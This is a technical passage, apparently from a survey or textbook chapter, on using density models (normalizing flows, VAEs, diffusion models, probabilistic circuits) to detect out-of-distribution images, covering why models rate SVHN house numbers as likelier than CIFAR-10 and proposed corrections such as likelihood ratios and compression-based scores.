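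With standard methods, the time needed to compute a determinant grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow avoid this by leaving half the values unchanged in each layer and using them to compute how to scale and shift the other half. This makes the Jacobian triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The likelihood is exact and takes one pass, but the network can use only layers of this restricted kind and can't compress its input.

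A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) generates an image by drawing a short code z from a simple distribution p(z), decoding it and adding noise. To obtain the exact likelihood of an image, one would have to integrate over all the codes that could have produced it, and this is infeasible for a realistic network. The VAE therefore has an encoder q(z|x) that proposes plausible codes for x, and the detector computes the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

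ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

The first term is high when the proposed codes decode to something close to x. The second term lowers the score when the encoder's distribution of codes for x is far from p(z). The detector estimates the first term from one or more random codes, each of which requires a pass through the decoder.

The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood depends on how well the encoder's codes match those that could have produced x. An OOD image may therefore get a low score because its density is low or because the encoder, trained only on in-distribution images, produces poor codes for it. The second effect might help a detector, but it means the score does not measure density alone.

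*Continuous flows* replace the layers of a normalizing flow with a velocity field u_t, computed by a network, that gradually carries noise at time 0 to data at time 1. To score an image, a numerical solver follows its path x_t back to the noise vector z and adds up the divergence of the field along the way:

log p(x) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(x_t) dt

The divergence ∇·u_t is the rate at which neighbouring points move apart, and density falls as they spread out. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can be converted into continuous flows, so the same formula applies to them.

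The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian of u_t. Computing it exactly for an input with D values takes D backward passes through the network, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). For a CIFAR-10 image, that means 3,072 passes at each step of the solver. Most implementations instead use Hutchinson's estimator, which draws a random vector ε, for example with entries of +1 and −1, and computes εᵀJε, where J is the Jacobian. If J has rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), the result is 11 when the two entries of ε have the same sign and 5 when they differ. The average is 8, the sum of the diagonal entries 3 and 5. Each random vector takes only one backward pass, but the estimate is noisy, so the same image can get different scores in two runs.

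According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), the likelihoods of diffusion models are typically only approximate because both the network and the numerical solution are approximations. Newer methods reduce the computation needed. The method in *StAD* (2026) needs about a quarter as many network evaluations as Hutchinson's estimator with one random vector. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) trains networks to evaluate likelihoods in one to eight steps.

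*Probabilistic circuits* compute a density from sums and products of simple distributions. A product node multiplies the densities of separate groups of variables, while a sum node takes a weighted average of several densities for the same group. A mixture of Gaussians, each with uncorrelated variables, is a circuit with a single sum node. Because of these restrictions, a circuit can compute the exact likelihood in one pass. It can also compute exact integrals, such as the likelihood of an image with missing pixels, which is why researchers have built a batch test on circuits. The tradeoff is that circuits usually fit natural images less closely than the other neural models do.

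### Bits per dimension

The log-likelihood of an image grows in size with the number of pixels, so researchers usually report *bits per dimension*:

bpd(x) = −log p(x) / (D · log 2)

Here D is the number of values in x, and a lower result means a higher likelihood. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports a result of 3.08 on CIFAR-10 for Flow++, a normalizing flow from 2019.

Bits per dimension corresponds to file size in lossless compression. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) explain in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* that a compressor based on a probability model can store an image x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 8 bits per value, or 3,072 bytes. Their PixelCNN averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, or about 1,200 bytes per image.

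A small difference in bits per dimension corresponds to a large difference in likelihood. For an image with 3,072 values, a gap of 0.1 equals 307 bits, or 213 *nats* (the unit of natural logarithms), which is a factor of e^213, or about 10^92, in likelihood. Zhang and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 model on faces from CelebA, which averaged 3.33 bits per dimension. The average face scored about 447 nats below the average CIFAR-10 image. These averages don't show how much scores vary within each dataset, which also affects how well a detector separates the two.

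Log-densities from different studies are comparable only on the same pixel scale. Dividing all pixel values by 256 raises the log-density by 8 bits per dimension without changing the images, so researchers have to correct for this with an offset. Rescaling doesn't affect a detector's decisions, because the scores and the threshold shift by the same amount.

The same reasoning applies to fast approximations. On CIFAR-10, the average likelihoods from *StAD*'s method and Hutchinson's estimator differed by about 0.02 bits per dimension, or 43 nats per image. A constant difference of this size would not matter if the user calibrated with the same method, but differences that vary between images could change which images the detector flags. On 2,048 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the two methods' estimates had a correlation as high as 0.98.

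*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that training for the best likelihoods usually takes several million iterations, often a week or more, and introduces a method that needs about 300,000. However, a better average likelihood on in-distribution test data does not necessarily make a better detector, because detection also depends on the scores of OOD inputs.

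### Density in a classifier's features

Morningstar and colleagues suggest that Bishop's early success may have depended on the low dimension of his data. The internal layers of a modern classifier can lower the dimension of image data by reducing each image to perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features. The user can then fit a density to the features of the training images and apply the same threshold rule to that density.

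Salehi and colleagues list a well-known method from 2018 that fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and scores an input by its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the closest class:

score(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. For each class, this is the d² of the worked example, computed from features. Since the log-density of a Gaussian equals a constant minus half of d², a threshold on the distance to the closest class is equivalent to a threshold on the highest class density. The calculation adds little computation to running the classifier. With 512 features, Σ has about 131,000 free entries instead of 4.7 million.

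*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) uses a kernel density estimate in a model's feature space, which avoids assuming that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. The method flags an input if its estimated density is lower than that of every training example. The paper argues that the estimate needs to measure how close an input is to the training examples, but need not match the process that produced the data.

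Features can also make differences in content easier to detect. Salehi and colleagues note that an input may be close to the training data in raw pixels but far from it in a learned representation. A picture of a new animal on a familiar background might be one example.

The disadvantage of using a classifier's features is that the classifier discards information it does not need to predict its labels. If two images have the same features, the detector must give them the same score, however different their pixels are. A classifier that has learned to ignore colour might hide a fault in a camera's colour sensor. Training the classifier also requires labels, whereas training a density model on the pixels does not. Fitting the density to an autoencoder's codes requires no labels, but the codes lose information too.

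Le Lan and Dinh show that an invertible change of representation, which loses no information, can make high-density inputs low-density and the reverse. A detector that uses pixel density and one that uses feature density can therefore disagree about whether an input is unusual, even if both densities are estimated perfectly.

*VOLTA* (2026) provides some evidence on how well feature-space densities work, by testing OOD detectors for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which separates 100 kinds of object, with uniform noise as the OOD data. VOLTA's own method reached an AUROC of 0.902, far above every other method tested except Mahalanobis distance and Posterior Networks, which both rely on density estimation. However, those two methods had very poorly calibrated class probabilities on in-distribution images. Uniform noise also looks nothing like a photograph, so detecting it does not show that a method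 can recognise a new kind of object.

### Advantages over a sample-based test

A density-based detector classifies each input as it arrives. All these models except kernel density estimates can do this without the training data. Deleting the data does not guarantee confidentiality, though, because an overfitted model may still contain details of individual training examples.

Judging every input separately also produces more false alarms. A hospital that reviews each flagged scan by hand may want a false positive rate of 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, but lower rates require larger calibration sets. At 0.1 percent, only about one scan in a calibration set of 1,000 falls below the threshold, so the threshold is very imprecise.

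The method also relies on OOD inputs having lower likelihoods than in-distribution ones, and this assumption can fail badly. The PixelCNN gave higher likelihoods on average to the house numbers of SVHN, which it was not trained on, than to CIFAR-10 images (2.13 versus 3.12 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely).

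## Why do density models rate some unfamiliar data as more likely than their training data?

The higher likelihoods for house numbers are not peculiar to one network. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found them in normalizing flows, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, although these models compute or approximate the likelihood in different ways. They studied the flow Glow most closely. The table gives its average results in bits per dimension:

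| Training data | Held-out images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the gap is about 2,290 nats per image. The whole histogram of SVHN log-likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few extreme images can't account for the gap. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore accept nearly every SVHN image. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured an AUROC of 0.055 for their own Glow model on this pair of datasets, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

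Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained Glow on CelebA and tested it on SVHN. After training on ImageNet, Glow gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN gives lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10, as one would expect.

Their further experiments rule out several simple causes. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. The Jacobian determinant in the flow's likelihood formula was a possible cause, since this term alone raised SVHN above CIFAR-10, but a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image also gave SVHN higher likelihoods. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

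But as Nalisnick and colleagues point out in their later paper on typicality, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like SVHN. Any explanation has to account for both the high density the model assigns to SVHN images and their absence from its samples.

Newer models have the same problem. Bomatter and colleagues (2026) trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods detected SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.105. When the flow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.980. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports the reversal in diffusion models, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) reports it in continuous flows that synthesise speech.

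### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution q is H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)], the average negative log-density of its own samples. It is low when q concentrates on a small region. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use it to split the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to data from q:

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

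The KL term lowers the likelihood of data that fit the model badly, which is what a detector needs. But the entropy term has nothing to do with the model. Samples from p itself have a KL term of zero and average −H(p), so data from q get a higher average likelihood than the model's own samples whenever

H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p)

Suppose p is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and q has the same mean but a variance of 0.01. The log-density of p at x is −0.92 − x²/2. The average x² is 1 for samples from p and 0.01 for samples from q, so their average log-densities under p are −1.42 and −0.92. The identity gives the same result for q. H(q) is −0.88 (the entropy of continuous data can be negative) and KL(q‖p) is 1.81, so the average is −(−0.88) − 1.81, or about −0.92.

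With 3,072 independent dimensions of this kind, the difference adds up to 1,521 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also use Chebyshev's inequality to show when such a difference in averages carries over to individual inputs. A random input from q has a higher likelihood than one from p with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the difference between the averages and σ² is the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood. Here σ² is about 1,536, so the probability is at least 99.9 percent. A detector that flags low likelihoods therefore fails almost every time, even though the density p is exactly right.

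Nalisnick and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. They approximated the log-density near the common mean by a quadratic function and showed that, for a version of Glow with a constant determinant, smaller variance implies higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. They call the approximation crude because it is accurate only close to the mean. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihoods of both datasets.

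Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy more directly by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. For Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. The models now rated the SVHN images as less likely than CIFAR-10 or CelebA images, although the content of the SVHN images was the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 grey levels, and a person could still read the house numbers easily. However, noise also makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of the low-level features discussed below.

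The results for Glow give a rough idea of the sizes of the entropy and KL terms. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The entropy of SVHN can't be higher than that, because no model's average can be lower than the entropy. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on the same images, so the KL term, which is the penalty for the mismatch between the model and SVHN, was at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image. But if the entropy is close to 2.057, the KL term would have had to exceed 1.41 bits per dimension for the model to rate SVHN as less likely than CIFAR-10.

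The identity holds for any model and any data, so it does not explain why the penalty was so small. Low entropy also does not guarantee a high likelihood. A dataset of 100 typical CIFAR-10 photographs, repeated many times, would have an entropy of only log 100, or 4.6 nats. Each photograph would keep its ordinary likelihood, and the KL term would make up the difference. SVHN gets high likelihoods because its individual images are simple in a way the model can exploit, and the dataset's entropy measures that simplicity only indirectly.

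### Typical sets

Typical sets explain how a model can give high density to images it never generates. An input x belongs to the typical set of p if its negative log-density is close to the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε. In high dimensions, this set can hold nearly all the probability and still exclude the points with the highest density.

The standard example is a normal distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density is −2,823 at the origin, which is the mode, and decreases by half the squared distance from the origin. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Samples therefore lie in a thin shell about √3,072 = 55.4 from the origin. Their log-density averages −4,359, which is 1,536 nats lower than at the mode. If the typical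 set is defined as the points whose log-density is within 100 nats of that average, it is the shell between distances 53.6 and 57.2 and contains about 99 percent of all samples.

The model almost never draws a point near the mode because the region around it has so little volume. A ball with half the typical radius has 2^3072 (about 10^925) times less volume than the full ball. The density at the origin is only about 10^667 times that in the shell, so the chance of a sample landing in the smaller ball is less than 1 in 10^250.

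Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution over images whose mean is uniform grey. The grey image has the highest density, but every sample looks like noise. They conjecture that something similar happens in trained models. An entirely black image had the highest density of all the inputs they tested on their FashionMNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one.

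If they are right, a model should rate SVHN images as more likely than both its training data and its own samples. Kamkari and colleagues observed this pattern in a flow trained on FashionMNIST, which gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images. Because a model's samples match its distribution perfectly, this is strong evidence that the reversal does not come from a failure to fit the in-distribution images.

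The shell is a less convincing description of real photographs. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) know of proofs that log-likelihoods concentrate around their average only for special families, such as distributions with log-concave densities, and photographs don't belong to these families. Likelihoods within CIFAR-10 vary widely. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, both the highest and the lowest likelihoods under their CIFAR-10 model belonged to CIFAR-10 images. Some CIFAR-10 images, though not many, have likelihoods far above the dataset's average, and those with the highest were simple pictures with plain backgrounds.

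Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known true distribution, which they defined by training a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10. They generated 80,000 images from this model. To make outliers, they set half the values in the latent code to zero before decoding, which moves the code closer to the centre of its distribution. The outliers had higher densities under the true model than ordinary samples did, as measured by a lower bound on the density. Wang and colleagues then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, on the 80,000 images. Both correctly rated the outliers as more likely than ordinary samples.

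In this experiment, the energy-based model separated the two groups much less clearly than the true density did, so its weaker preference for outliers was an error. Such models sometimes give lower likelihoods to OOD photographs than to their training data, but this result suggests that those lower likelihoods don't necessarily mean the models are more accurate.

### Low-level features and network architecture

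Neither entropy nor typical sets specify which properties of an image make it likely under a trained network. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for these properties inside the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow. In effect, each layer uses the pixels it leaves unchanged to predict each remaining pixel x, subtracts the prediction x̂ and rescales the error:

new value = (x − x̂) · eˢ

The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the values s, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies the layer's prediction error, which makes the noise vector's values larger and lowers its density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where the layer's predictions are accurate.

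Suppose this is the last layer and the error is 0.1. With s = 2.30, the new value is 1, and the pixel adds 2.30 − 0.5 − 0.92 = 0.88 to the log-likelihood. If the error is 0.01, the layer can use s = 4.61, and the pixel adds 3.19. Each tenfold reduction in the error adds 2.3 nats per pixel, regardless of what the picture shows.

The unchanged and predicted pixels usually alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can use the neighbours of every pixel it predicts. Networks trained on FashionMNIST accurately predicted the pixels of MNIST digits, which were not in their training data. Their values of s were largest in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour, and SVHN and MNIST have many such patches.

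Kirichenko and colleagues then made the layers predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the missing half poorly, but later layers reconstructed halves of MNIST digits almost perfectly. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, and the next layer decoded it. So the flow can reach a high likelihood without learning what the training images have in common.

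Making these shortcuts harder to use improved the ranking. With a mask that forces information through several layers before it can return to the same part of the image, FashionMNIST became more likely than MNIST on average. A narrow bottleneck inside the prediction networks had the same effect. On CelebA, both changes reduced SVHN's advantage but did not remove it. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a flow on a classifier's features instead of on pixels, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73. Each feature vector had 1,792 values, still about half as many as the image, so the lower dimension probably does not fully explain the improvement. They also saw no reversal on two tabular datasets.

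Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much of the likelihood depends on such local detail. They calculated how far each pixel differed from the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference was, and summed the log-probabilities over the image. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihoods from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. For the likelihoods from a small Glow given only patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlation was above 0.95.

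The training data had little influence on how the models ranked images by likelihood. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a large collection of assorted small photographs produced almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation above 0.96 for every pair. A detector based on these likelihoods mostly measures how smooth an image is.

In another experiment, Schirrmeister and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks lie). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixed images looked much more like the images that supplied the phases, but their likelihoods had a correlation below 0.05 with the likelihoods of those images and above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes. This is the clearest evidence that the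 objects in an image hardly affect its likelihood.

Convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, are part of the cause. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them in Glow with layers that connect all pixels. For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the model fit FashionMNIST less well, averaging 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

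However, the reversal also occurs in a model without convolutions or coupling layers. Wang and colleagues fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10, and its AUROC on SVHN was 0.02, lower than for any of the flows. A Gaussian learns only the mean of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. These are also low-level features, so the result supports the view that such features dominate the likelihood. But it also means that the mechanisms Kirichenko and colleagues found in coupling layers are only one way this can happen.

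### Estimation error

If CIFAR-10's distribution can never produce an image of a house number, the true density of such images under it is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) defends this view against the typical-set explanation.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the typical-set explanation can apply to the true distribution only if SVHN images lie in the support of CIFAR-10, the set of inputs that distribution can produce. No detector could then separate the datasets perfectly, because some inputs could have come from either. A wrong model could also be a better detector than the right one. To show this, they treated one Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on its samples. The second model fitted those samples less well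 than the first (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45) but detected CelebA faces slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96). They find it more plausible that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap at all.

Overlap is less of a problem than this suggests, because distributions that overlap can still be almost perfectly separable. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, both normal distributions can in principle produce any point, so they have the same support and no detector can separate them perfectly. In 3,072 dimensions, however, samples from the distribution with variance 1 lie about 55 units from the origin, and samples from the other lie about 5.5 units from it. A detector that measures this distance would make errors so rarely that nobody would ever see one.

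Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For a long series of independent tosses of a coin with a 75 percent chance of heads, the most likely sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 percent heads. Replacing one of these with the all-heads sequence would produce a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability explains why all heads should count as OOD. This is a fair objection to using the typical set to define OOD, but it does not affect the typical-set explanation of why a model never generates its most likely images.

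A small error in the model can make OOD data more likely than in-distribution data. If the true distribution is uniform over a million images, each has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The OOD dataset contains 10,000 other images, which should have a probability of zero. A model that moves 1 percent of the total probability to these images gives each of them 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, while each in-distribution image falls to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model now rates every OOD image as more likely than every in-distribution image. Yet the average log-likelihood on in-distribution data has dropped by only 0.01 nats, and 99 percent of the model's samples are still in-distribution images. With 100 OOD images instead of 10,000, moving 0.01 percent of the probability is enough.

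This works only if there are far fewer OOD images than in-distribution ones. Zhang and colleagues think that is plausible for SVHN and MNIST, because far more combinations of pixels give a textured image than a smooth one. In the extreme case, an image with a single colour, the first pixel determines all the others.

Maximum likelihood training does little to correct such an error, since the training data contain no house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues prove more generally that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both have the same training likelihood, so the kind of solution the model reaches depends on the architecture and the training method.

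A flow can learn to give SVHN low likelihoods if its training explicitly penalises high ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 while minimising that of SVHN, and it separated the two clearly. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found no loss of likelihood on in-distribution data. But the effect did not generalise to other datasets. After RealNVP had learned to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, it still gave SVHN about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

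Models can also be wrong because they are too simple. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives an example with data in two narrow clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, where there are practically no data because 0 is ten standard deviations from the centre of either cluster.

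### Thin regions with high density

Kamkari and colleagues offer a geometric reason why such errors would favour simple images. They use the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay within the data. A circle drawn on paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each point has two coordinates. Photographs likewise fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and simple images can vary in fewer ways than complex ones.

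Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The in-distribution component is shaped like a pancake, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The OOD component is shaped like a needle, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. It has a small weight δ, so the model draws only a share δ of its samples from there. The ratio of the two peak densities is

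density of needle / density of pancake = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, only 1 sample in 1,000 comes from the needle, but its peak density is ten times higher. Its density is high despite its small probability because it takes up so little volume.

The effect is far stronger for images because they have thousands of dimensions. If the OOD region is ten times thinner than the in-distribution region in each of 100 directions, the density ratio is roughly δ · 10^100. Even if the weight δ were 10⁻⁵⁰, so small that nobody would ever see a sample from the OOD region, the density there would still be 10^50 times higher than in the in-distribution region.

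This also explains why the reversal runs in one direction. A region of complex images, such as CIFAR-10 for a model trained on SVHN, has more dimensions and more volume than a region of simple images. If the model assigned high density throughout that region, the region's total probability would be substantial, and the model would generate such images. Since the total probability over all images is one, less would be left for the training data, and the training likelihood would fall.

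But an image space contains countless thin regions, and geometry alone doesn't explain why the high density falls on house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with the findings on architecture, that networks which learn local pixel correlations raise the density wherever those correlations occur. Those findings come from normalizing flows, and Kamkari and colleagues only hypothesise that other density models behave similarly.

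### Which explanations conflict

Most of these explanations fit together. The geometric explanation is that simple images can have high density while accounting for very little probability, and low-level features explain why networks assign them that density. Both explanations are compatible with estimation error, and Kamkari and colleagues assume that in-distribution and OOD images occupy separate regions. The entropy identity holds in every case. When a change of architecture makes MNIST less likely relative to FashionMNIST, the change must come from the KL terms, because the entropies of the two datasets stay the same.

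Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could rate SVHN as more likely than CIFAR-10, because of the difference in entropy. Zhang and colleagues argue that a perfect model would give SVHN a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the supports are separate and the model is perfect, KL(q‖p) is infinite and the average log-likelihood of SVHN is minus infinity. They add that actual models give finite values, which suggests that a poor fit may be part of the problem.

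More CIFAR-10 images would not resolve the disagreement. Both sides agree that house numbers have negligible total probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution, so even a very large sample would contain none. The PixelCNN++ that learned to reject OOD images without losing likelihood is not evidence for either side, because lowering the density in a region with almost no probability does not reduce the likelihood of held-out data, whether the original density there was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of separate supports is untestable.

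The architecture experiments show that flows trained on the same FashionMNIST images can assign MNIST a higher or lower likelihood than FashionMNIST, depending on the mask or the bottleneck. Some of these models must therefore have the wrong density for MNIST. But the experiments don't show which ranking is correct, and a better fit to FashionMNIST doesn't mean that a model's density is more accurate on other data.

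An experiment with a known distribution can separate the two views. Wang and colleagues have done half of it, using a true density that was higher for the outliers, and the trained models reproduced that ranking. The other half needs a true density known to be lower for smooth, simple images than for the training data. If flows and PixelCNNs trained on samples from that density still rated the simple images as more likely, this would show that estimation error alone can cause the reversal. Wang and colleagues considered using an energy-based model as the true distribution for this half, but decided against it because the available methods for sampling from such models are too unreliable.

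## Can the likelihood score be corrected?

A corrected score only has to rate the house numbers in SVHN as more anomalous than CIFAR-10 photographs, using quantities that a trained density model can supply, even if the reason likelihoods fail remains disputed. Researchers have proposed many such scores since 2018, and most need something beyond the model, such as a second model, a compression program or extra optimisation for each input. Several reached an AUROC above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the papers that introduced them, but the same scores often did much worse in later studies with other models and datasets.

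### Background models

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide each input into a background part x_B, such as the black area around a digit, and a semantic part x_S, such as the digit itself. If the two parts are independent, p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S), and a large background can dominate the product. They therefore train a second density model p₀ on corrupted copies of the training data and score an input by the log-likelihood ratio

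LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

An input with a low ratio is considered anomalous. Images are corrupted by selecting each pixel with probability μ, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and replacing its value with a random one. This destroys the shapes but preserves much of the background's overall statistics. Both models should then give the background x_B about the same density, so the background terms cancel, leaving only the semantic terms.

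For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. When MNIST was the out-of-distribution data, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089, and the likelihood ratio raised this to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.930.

Ren and colleagues developed the method for DNA, where the confounding factor is the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. They trained a network on fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, which was better than any other method they tried but far from reliable.

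The method needs a second trained model and a good choice of μ. Ren and colleagues trained this background model only on corrupted in-distribution data, although Bomatter and colleagues describe it as trained on OOD data. Ren and colleagues did use OOD examples, such as greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images, to choose μ and the regularisation strength, and they report that simulated OOD data can also be used for this.

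The ratio can also cause a reversal that doesn't occur with the plain likelihood. Kim and Yoon applied the ratio to ResFlow, another normalizing flow, and it did well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.851. But for a model trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, the AUROC fell from 0.979 with the plain likelihood to 0.087 with the ratio.

### Compressed size

An ordinary compression program can replace the background model. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image had a single colour. The likelihoods from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size across twelve datasets ranged from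 −0.90 to −0.96. File size alone, which requires no training, gave an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihoods.

Their corrected score subtracts the file size:

S(x) = bpd(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image, also in bits per dimension. A high score indicates an anomalous image. A program that stores an image in b bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so S is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model.

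Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.1 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 as a compressed file, which gives a score of 3.1 − 5.0 = −1.9. A house number takes 2.1 under the model and 3.0 as a compressed file, which gives −0.9. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its higher score makes it the more anomalous of the two, because the model saves fewer bits relative to the compressor.

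Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a possible threshold, because a score above zero means the compressor describes the image better than the trained model does. In this example, both images score below zero, so both would pass. A user would therefore still need to set the threshold with in-distribution data.

The result depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with the newer format FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG 2000. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, JPEG 2000 did no better than guessing, at 0.493, while FLIF reached 0.997. No compressor was best on both pairs, although Serrà and colleagues expect better compressors to give better detectors. For some kinds of data, there may be no suitable compressor.

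Whether the correction works also depends on the model. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, applied it to a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on uniform random noise. The plain likelihood detected the noise perfectly, but the PNG-corrected score had an AUROC of 0.032. The correction subtracts an image's compressed size from the number of bits the model assigns it, and uniform noise cannot be compressed below 8 bits per dimension on average. Glow assigned the noise 9.38 bits per dimension, so the corrected score under Glow would be at most about 1.4. The VAE assigned it only 5.98, which gives a score of at most −2.0, low enough to make the noise look like normal data.

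Ren and colleagues' ratio also failed on this VAE, with an AUROC of 0.265 for SVHN. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the narrow code forces a VAE to smooth out the background, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a background model reveals little.

### Ensembles and refitted codes

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train five density models that differ in their random starting weights. They then compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

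WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

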